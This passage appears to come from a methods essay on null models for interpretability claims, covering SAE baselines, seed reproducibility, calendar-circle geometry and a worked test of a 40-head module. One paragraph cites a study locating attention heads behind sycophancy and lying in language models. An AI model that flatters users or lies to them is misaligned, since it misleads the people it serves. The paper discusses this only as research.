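| Chess board reconstruction | Trained far better | Unknown |
| Mary and John edits | Not applicable | Trained clearly better |

No score appears to have passed both nulls so far. This is partly unavoidable for tests of behaviour, because an untrained network can't do a task like the Mary and John one, so there is no behaviour for the features to control.

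*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) responds to Heap and colleagues with a different null model. It compares the features that researchers have labelled with a concept to random features from the same dictionary, matched in number and distribution across layers. This tests whether the labels pick out the right features, but not whether the dictionary is better than a random one.

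### Do the same features come back?

Another approach is to train several SAEs with different seeds and see whether they find the same features. Random dictionaries would match only by chance. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares the similarity of SAE directions across seeds with that chance level. After short training runs, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity was still within 1.5% of chance.

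*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, many benchmark scores were already close to those of the larger run, but only 2% of features had a close match in it, rising to 29% with 50 million tokens. Reproducibility is therefore a much stricter test than the usual scores. The SAEs need different random starting points, though, because Korznikov and colleagues found that many directions stay close to their starting points early in training. Two SAEs with the same start could match without having learned the same thing.

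A feature that doesn't recur across SAEs isn't necessarily noise. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable features mostly respond to rare surface forms and have little effect individually, but they lie in low-dimensional subspaces that do recur and that different SAEs divide differently. Testing whether features recur can't replace the random-network null, because a feature for the word "file" could also recur every time in a random network.

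### Circles of days and months

Some claims are about how features are arranged. In the best-known example, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles, each in calendar order.

Shuffling the labels gives a simple null. Ignoring rotation and direction, seven days can go around a circle in 6!/2 = 360 orders, so a random shuffle gives the right order with probability 1/360, or about 0.003. This test only works if the researcher chooses the plane without using the order of the days, because seven points in a high-dimensional space can usually be projected onto a circle in any order.

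The right order is therefore unlikely to be an accident, but it may not require much learning. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived the circle from word counts:

1. Simple word-embedding models learn only from which words appear near each other. Their main components follow the leading eigenvectors of a table with entries of about log(P_ij / P_i P_j), where P_ij is the probability that words i and j appear together, and P_i and P_j are their separate probabilities.
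2. For months, the entries depend almost entirely on how far apart the two months are. Moving every month forward by one leaves the table nearly unchanged.
3. The eigenvectors of such a table are sines and cosines that run around the year.
4. Nearby months appear together most often, and this fades smoothly with distance, so the slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues. Month m then has the coordinates cos(30°m) and sin(30°m), which form a circle.

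Smoothness produces waves here, much as it produces phantom oscillations in time series. Word embeddings trained on Wikipedia have the predicted circle, with ripples added by faster waves, and so do large language models. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) found a circle for months even in a model trained on text without word order. A circle in a language model is real structure, but it doesn't show that the model has learned anything about the calendar beyond which words occur together.

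These statistics are hard to remove. Karkada and colleagues deleted every sentence in which two months appeared together, and the circle largely remained, because many other words vary with the season and still carry the information. A null dataset would have to remove the seasonal pattern from the whole vocabulary.

### Is anything between Monday and Tuesday?

The 2024 paper also suggested that the circle is continuous, because "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this with better controls, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved days by similar amounts.

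Moving the activation along the circle barely changed the hour the model predicted. A move of the same length in a direction outside the circle, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours. When Gupta and colleagues moved an early layer's activation steadily around the circle of weekdays, the model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days. Weekdays in ordinary web text also formed seven clusters with little between them. The evidence favours seven separate states arranged in a circle, which a smooth curve drawn through seven points would have hidden.

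### Lobes, crystals and the overall shape

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for larger patterns among the 16,000 features of an SAE for Gemma-2-2B. They grouped features that tend to fire in the same stretches of text and found that each group's directions also lie close together, forming "lobes" such as one for code and mathematics. The match between groups and directions was 954 standard deviations above the match for shuffled group labels. A classifier that predicted a feature's lobe from its direction did 74 standard deviations better than one given random directions.

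These nulls rule out chance, but they destroy every relation between a feature's direction and when it fires. Texts about code share vocabulary, and words that appear in the same documents get similar vectors even in simple word embeddings. The lobes could therefore have the same origin as the circle of months. A test for anything more would have to compare these lobes with lobes in word embeddings or in a re-randomised network.

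Li and colleagues also searched for "crystals", in which pairs of related words form parallelograms or trapezoids. For example, Austria–Vienna and Switzerland–Bern form a trapezoid if the steps from country to capital are parallel but differ in length. The first search found mostly noise. In the model's activations, the shapes improved greatly after linear discriminant analysis removed distracting directions such as word length. But this method picks the directions that best separate labelled groups, so it would also tighten groups with random labels, especially when there are more dimensions than examples. Repeating the whole procedure with shuffled labels would show how much of the improvement is real.

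The comparison for the overall shape of the feature cloud was a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction. The real cloud's variance falls off across directions as a power law, most steeply in the middle layers, but almost any set of correlated vectors would differ from such a Gaussian. A covariance-matched null can't test the power law either, because it keeps the same variances. A more useful comparison is with SAEs trained on re-randomised networks, which would show whether the power law comes from the network's training.

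## How should a new claim be tested?

Suppose a researcher reports that 40 attention heads in a language model form a module. Like Pythia-410M, the model has 24 layers of 16 heads, or 384 heads in all. The claim and its numbers are invented, but realistic enough to show the whole procedure.

### Turning the claim into a number

The researcher ablates each head in turn and records how much the output of every head in later layers changes. This gives a connection strength for each pair of heads in different layers. The cohesion of a group is then

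C = (sum of s_ij) / (sum of m_ij)

Both sums run over all connected pairs in the group. s_ij is the strength between heads i and j, and m_ij is the average strength of all connections between their two layers. A cohesion of 1 means the heads connect no more strongly than others in the same layers. Dividing by these averages stops a group from scoring well just because its heads are in neighbouring layers.

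The researcher uses 2,000 prompts. A clustering algorithm searches for groups of heads on the first 1,000 and keeps the most cohesive group with at least 30 heads. That group has 40 heads and a cohesion of 1.71. On the other 1,000 prompts, the same heads score 1.62. The 1.62 is the score to test, because the search didn't use those prompts and so couldn't fit chance patterns in them.

### One null for each rival explanation

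The first row of this table shows the comparison many researchers would make. The other rows come from repeating the whole search on every surrogate, again using half the prompts for searching and half for scoring.

| Rival explanation | Null model | Mean C (standard deviation) | Surrogates at 1.62 or above | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any 40 heads would do | Random groups from the same layers, no search | 1.00 (0.05) | 0 of 999 | 0.001 |
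| The search always finds a cohesive group | Strengths shuffled between the same two layers | 1.31 (0.04) | 0 of 999 | 0.001 |
| Some heads connect strongly to everything | The same shuffle, keeping each head's total strength | 1.50 (0.05) | 7 of 999 | 0.008 |
| The architecture and embeddings produce the group | Weights shuffled within layers, embeddings kept | 1.22 (0.06) | 0 of 199 | 0.005 |

The researcher should write down the statistic, the search settings, the nulls and the threshold before running any surrogate, and keep the code that selected the heads, because a written description may not be enough to reproduce the selection. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) tried to reconstruct one of its own sets of ten heads from the procedure it describes, and recovered only three. An older version of the pipeline had selected the original set, and correcting one difference between the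 versions recovered seven.

The claim counts as supported only if it beats every null, so its p-value is the largest in the table, 0.008. Using several nulls needs no correction, because each extra null makes the test harder to pass. Testing several claims does require a correction, based on the number of groups the researcher tried, including any abandoned. With three groups, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/3, or 0.017, and the claim passes. With ten, the threshold would be 0.005 and the claim would fail.

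The effect size depends on the null model. The 40 heads connect 62% more strongly than others in their layers, but the search also finds groups 50% above average in randomized networks that preserve only each head's total connection strength. The module therefore accounts for only 12 of the 62 percentage points. This result describes how the heads are connected and doesn't establish what they do.

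*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), which looked for heads that matter for both sycophancy and lying, is a published example of the same problem. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, 13 of the top 15 for one task were also in the top 15 for the other. Important heads might lie in the same few layers whatever the task, so the paper also shuffled the heads only within layers. The overlap remained significant in all eight models tested. But the effect size reported for Gemma-2-2B, 12 times the overlap expected by chance, assumes that the heads could come from any layer. If they are concentrated in a few layers, the ratio against the within-layer null is smaller, and the paper should report that ratio beside the within-layer p-value.

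### Searching the real data but not the surrogates

In the invented example, the z-score is about 12 against random groups but 2.4 against the strictest null, which repeats the search on the surrogates. Nearly all the difference comes from repeating the search and from preserving each head's total strength.

Smaller choices, such as which cutoff or score to use, also count as searching. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) tested four heads that ablation had picked out in Gemma 4 31B. All four were among the 38 heads, out of 192, with the highest scores for copying text. With shuffled scores, the probability of this was 0.0013. The paper had fixed the cutoff of 38 in advance, but it also ran a test that let the shuffled data use the best of three cutoffs and three kinds of score, and the p-value rose to 0.0133. That is about what we'd expect, since four random heads all land in the top 50, the loosest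 cutoff, with probability 0.0042, and using three kinds of score almost triples that probability.

When a search covers thousands of features, the test should compare the largest real value with the largest value from each surrogate. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) did this for the difference in a feature's average activation between two sets of prompts. The largest difference was 31.55. Across 200 shuffles of the prompt labels, the largest difference averaged 1.43 and never reached 31.55. This shows that at least one feature distinguishes the two sets. The paper's top-ranked feature is a different one, with a difference of 11.87, so it needs its own comparison with the shuffled maxima. It would probably pass, because 95% of those maxima lay between 0.60 and 3.34.

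Selection can bias a test against the claim. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested whether probes that detect underspecified questions transfer to new domains, and chose the best layer for each new domain. This choice can only make transfer look better, so it can't explain the weak transfer the paper reports.

Testing a claim on separate data helps prevent overfitting to the data used to find the structure. Dahiya and Blondin chose attention heads on one set of prompts, calculated replacement activations on a second and measured the effect on a third. Henry selected "handoff layers" using half of the sentence pairs and tested them on the other half. The handoff layers beat the layers where separation peaks in 112 of 134 cases, compared with 113 when the same pairs were used for both steps, so overfitting to the sentences hardly mattered. But, as with circuits, new prompts can't replace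 repeating the search on the surrogates, because the 40 heads would still be the best of a huge number of possible groups.

### Counting the same evidence more than once

Across 29 models and 17 concepts, Henry's handoff layers beat the peak layers in 341 of 493 cases. These cases aren't independent, because results within a model tend to agree. In several models the handoff layer won for all 17 concepts, while in GPT-2 it won for only one. Treating the cases as independent coin flips would give a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁷. Henry instead calculated one win rate per model and tested the 29 rates, which gave p = 0.0013.

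A standard formula shows how much evidence correlated cases provide:

effective number of cases = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of cases, m is the number in each cluster, and ρ is the correlation between cases in the same cluster. If ρ is 0.3, 493 cases in clusters of 17 are equivalent to 85 independent cases.

Even 29 may overstate the number of independent models, since eight are Pythia models and five are OPT models, and models in a family share much of their design and training. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) makes this point about its 17 models and treats correlations across them as descriptive only.

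Attention heads within a layer share their inputs. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) compares retrieval heads, which retrieve information from earlier text, with other heads. It shuffles the "retrieval" and "other" labels only within each layer, so a difference between layers can't be mistaken for a difference between types of head.

### When the null is another training run

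Shuffled weights are a poor null for claims about what a stage of training did to a model, because the question is whether the change is larger than the ordinary variation between runs. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, used repeated runs of the same training method as the null.

They trained the language model Qwen3-1.7B further in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains on example answers, DPO trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning. For each resulting model, they recorded which SAE features in layer 14 were active together with which features in layer 22, and kept the 10,000 strongest links. The distance between two models is the number of links that appear in only one of them, divided by the number that appear in at least one.

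| Training | Distance between two runs | Distance from the original model | Runs further from the original than any two runs are from each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.034 to 0.038 | 0.057 to 0.062 | 5 of 5 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.030 to 0.033 | 0.032 to 0.036 | 1 of 4 |
| GRPO | 0.035 to 0.039 | 0.034 to 0.039 | 0 of 5 |

SFT clearly stands out. Reinforcement learning doesn't, although it raised accuracy on its training task by 36 percentage points.

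In an earlier analysis, the z-scores were −15.9 for SFT and −0.5 for reinforcement learning. (They are negative because the statistic measures similarity.) Both came from comparisons with six reinforcement-learning runs, which were a suitable null for reinforcement learning but not necessarily for SFT, whose runs might vary more or less. Chen and colleagues therefore trained four more SFT runs, and against these the SFT z-score is −17.8. Using the reinforcement-learning null for SFT made little difference here because the two methods happened to vary by similar amounts. If SFT runs had varied five times as much, that null would have made an unremarkable change look enormous.

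A null can also be wrong for the claim being tested. In the reinforcement-learning model, 1% of the active layer-22 features received 42.9% of the total link weight. The original model already had 42.7%, so reinforcement learning didn't cause this concentration. Shuffling the original model's link weights gave only about 33%, which shows that the concentration isn't due to chance but doesn't test whether reinforcement learning caused it.

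Chen and colleagues prove that the usual p-value floor of 1/(k + 1) also applies to k reruns, if the original model counts as just another run. Four reruns can therefore give a p-value of 0.2 at best, even with a z-score of −17.8. The six pairwise distances between the reruns don't lower that floor, because they all come from the same four runs. The team later trained 20 SFT runs, and the original model again stood apart from all of them, which gives a p-value of 1/21, or 0.048.

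The assumption behind this argument is false in one respect, because every run started from the original model. If each run only added its own random noise to the link strengths, two runs would differ from each other about 1.4 times as much as either differed from the original, because the difference between them would include both runs' noise. The reinforcement-learning runs differ from one another only about as much as they differ from the original. This rough calculation suggests that they share some change, even though the test didn't detect one. Chen and colleagues therefore call the result a non-detection and don't conclude that reinforcement learning left the links unchanged.

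### Rounding errors and mismatched hardware

Chen and colleagues also tried a second similarity measure, which accounts for the strength of the links. The 15 pairs of reinforcement-learning runs all scored 0.9989, 0.9990 or 0.9991. The standard deviation of these scores was 0.000046, less than half of the smallest recorded increment, 0.0001. SFT scored 0.9976, and dividing its small difference from their mean by that standard deviation gave a z-score of −30.7.

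They withdrew that z-score because the spread mostly reflected rounding. Their rule is to calculate a z-score only if the null's standard deviation is larger than the smallest step in the recorded values. The first measure passes, with a standard deviation 16 times the step. When they recalculated the second measure at full precision, SFT was still outside the range of its reruns, so rounding had not created the difference.

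At the extreme, the null values are all identical. Henry compared removing a concept's direction with removing ten random directions. In eight of 472 cases, the random removals had no measurable variance, which makes the z-score infinite. With only ten random removals, the p-value in each case still can't go below 1/11, or about 0.09.

Surrogates also need the same processing as the real network, including the same hardware. In the earlier analysis by Chen and colleagues, the number of DPO runs outside the range rose from none of four at 12 steps to two at 29 and all four at 60, so the effect seemed to grow with training. But the team had analysed the original model on a different type of GPU from most of the runs, and changing the GPU altered the links about as much as changing the random seed. When they used one type of GPU throughout, the counts were three, one and three, and they withdrew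 the claim.

### Can the test find a structure that is there?

A positive control checks whether the test would detect a real structure, by planting a known one and running the full analysis.

For the 40 heads, the researcher can take surrogates that keep each head's total strength, choose 40 heads at random and multiply the connections among them by a known factor. Suppose the test detects the planted group 4% of the time when the factor is 1.2, 40% when it is 1.5 and 99% when it is 1.8. A negative result would then be good evidence against a strong module, but almost no evidence against a weak one. The researcher should also check that the search returns the planted heads, since the test could reject the null because of some other group.

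Positive controls can reveal specific errors in a method. *Pattern-Based Matrix Analysis Under Permutations* (2026) built artificial attention heads of four known types, scrambled the order of their tokens and tried to recover the types. The method gave heads that attend only to their own position the "band" label, which is meant for heads that attend to a narrow band of nearby positions. A "band" label on a real head could therefore mean either type.

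Circuits are harder to plant. The compiled Tracr networks described earlier have known circuits, but most of their weights are zero, so a search method may do well on them and badly on trained networks. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, built 86 more realistic transformers with known circuits. They trained each one to follow a given algorithm:

1. Assign each step of the algorithm to particular attention heads or MLP layers in a new transformer.
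2. Run two inputs and replace one step's value with its value from the other input. Do the same to the matching part of the transformer, and train it to give the output that the algorithm gives.
3. Replace activations outside the circuit in the same way, and penalise the transformer if its output changes.
4. Train it on the task without replacements as well, so that it still gives the right answers.

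Step 3 is the main addition to an older method. Without it, parts outside the intended circuit can also affect the output, which makes the "known" circuit incomplete. In a comparison on 16 of these networks, ACDC clearly did better than a method that learns which components to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). EAP-IG was competitive with ACDC, while plain EAP did poorly. Failure on these networks is a strong reason to doubt a method, but a method that succeeds may still fail on a large language model, because the networks are small and each performs a single task.

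A test should also confirm that the intervention took place. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* notes that when the code for switching off heads silently fails, the overall results look exactly like a real null result. Its programs therefore check that this code is active at the start of each run and at intervals afterwards.

### Objections

The exemption for exploratory work applies as long as the researcher presents the 40 heads only as a candidate. Even then, setting aside half the prompts at the start takes little effort and lets a later test use data that played no part in the discovery.

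The compute required is a weaker objection to most of the nulls discussed here. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that rotations, label shuffles and reinitialising one block need no retraining, and 20 surrogates can be enough. The test can still take a lot of compute if the search is slow, because 20 surrogates mean 20 more searches. But with a threshold of 0.05, the researcher can stop as soon as one surrogate matches the real network, so weak claims often fail early. Nulls based on training runs need at least 19 reruns to reach a p-value of 0.05, which is feasible for a short fine-tuning run but usually not for pretraining a large model.

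Claims of usefulness also need a null, because a benchmark of usefulness can produce false positives without one, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues. This matters for those who argue that usefulness is more important than significance, and that if switching off certain heads fixes a problem, it may not matter whether they form a module. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) give a good example of a comparison with a null in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*. They selected eight heads in Pythia-410M using prompts made of repeated symbols, then tested them on a different task, deciding which of two statements was supported by more written reports. Removing the heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, while removing random heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.8. A harder null would use heads that matter for some unrelated task, because the eight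 heads might be important for almost every task.

The most serious objection is that enough data will reject any null. Extra prompts can cause this because they make ever smaller differences detectable, and a trained network is certain to differ from a randomised one in some way. Extra surrogates only make the p-value more precise. The remedy is to decide beforehand how large an effect would matter. Suppose the researcher had required the 40 heads to exceed the average surrogate by at least 0.10. The observed excess is 0.12, but if resampling the prompts gives a range of 0.08 to 0.16, the data don't show that the excess meets this requirement, despite the p-value of 0.008. A claim that a structure is absent also needs a limit set beforehand, and the whole range must fall below it.
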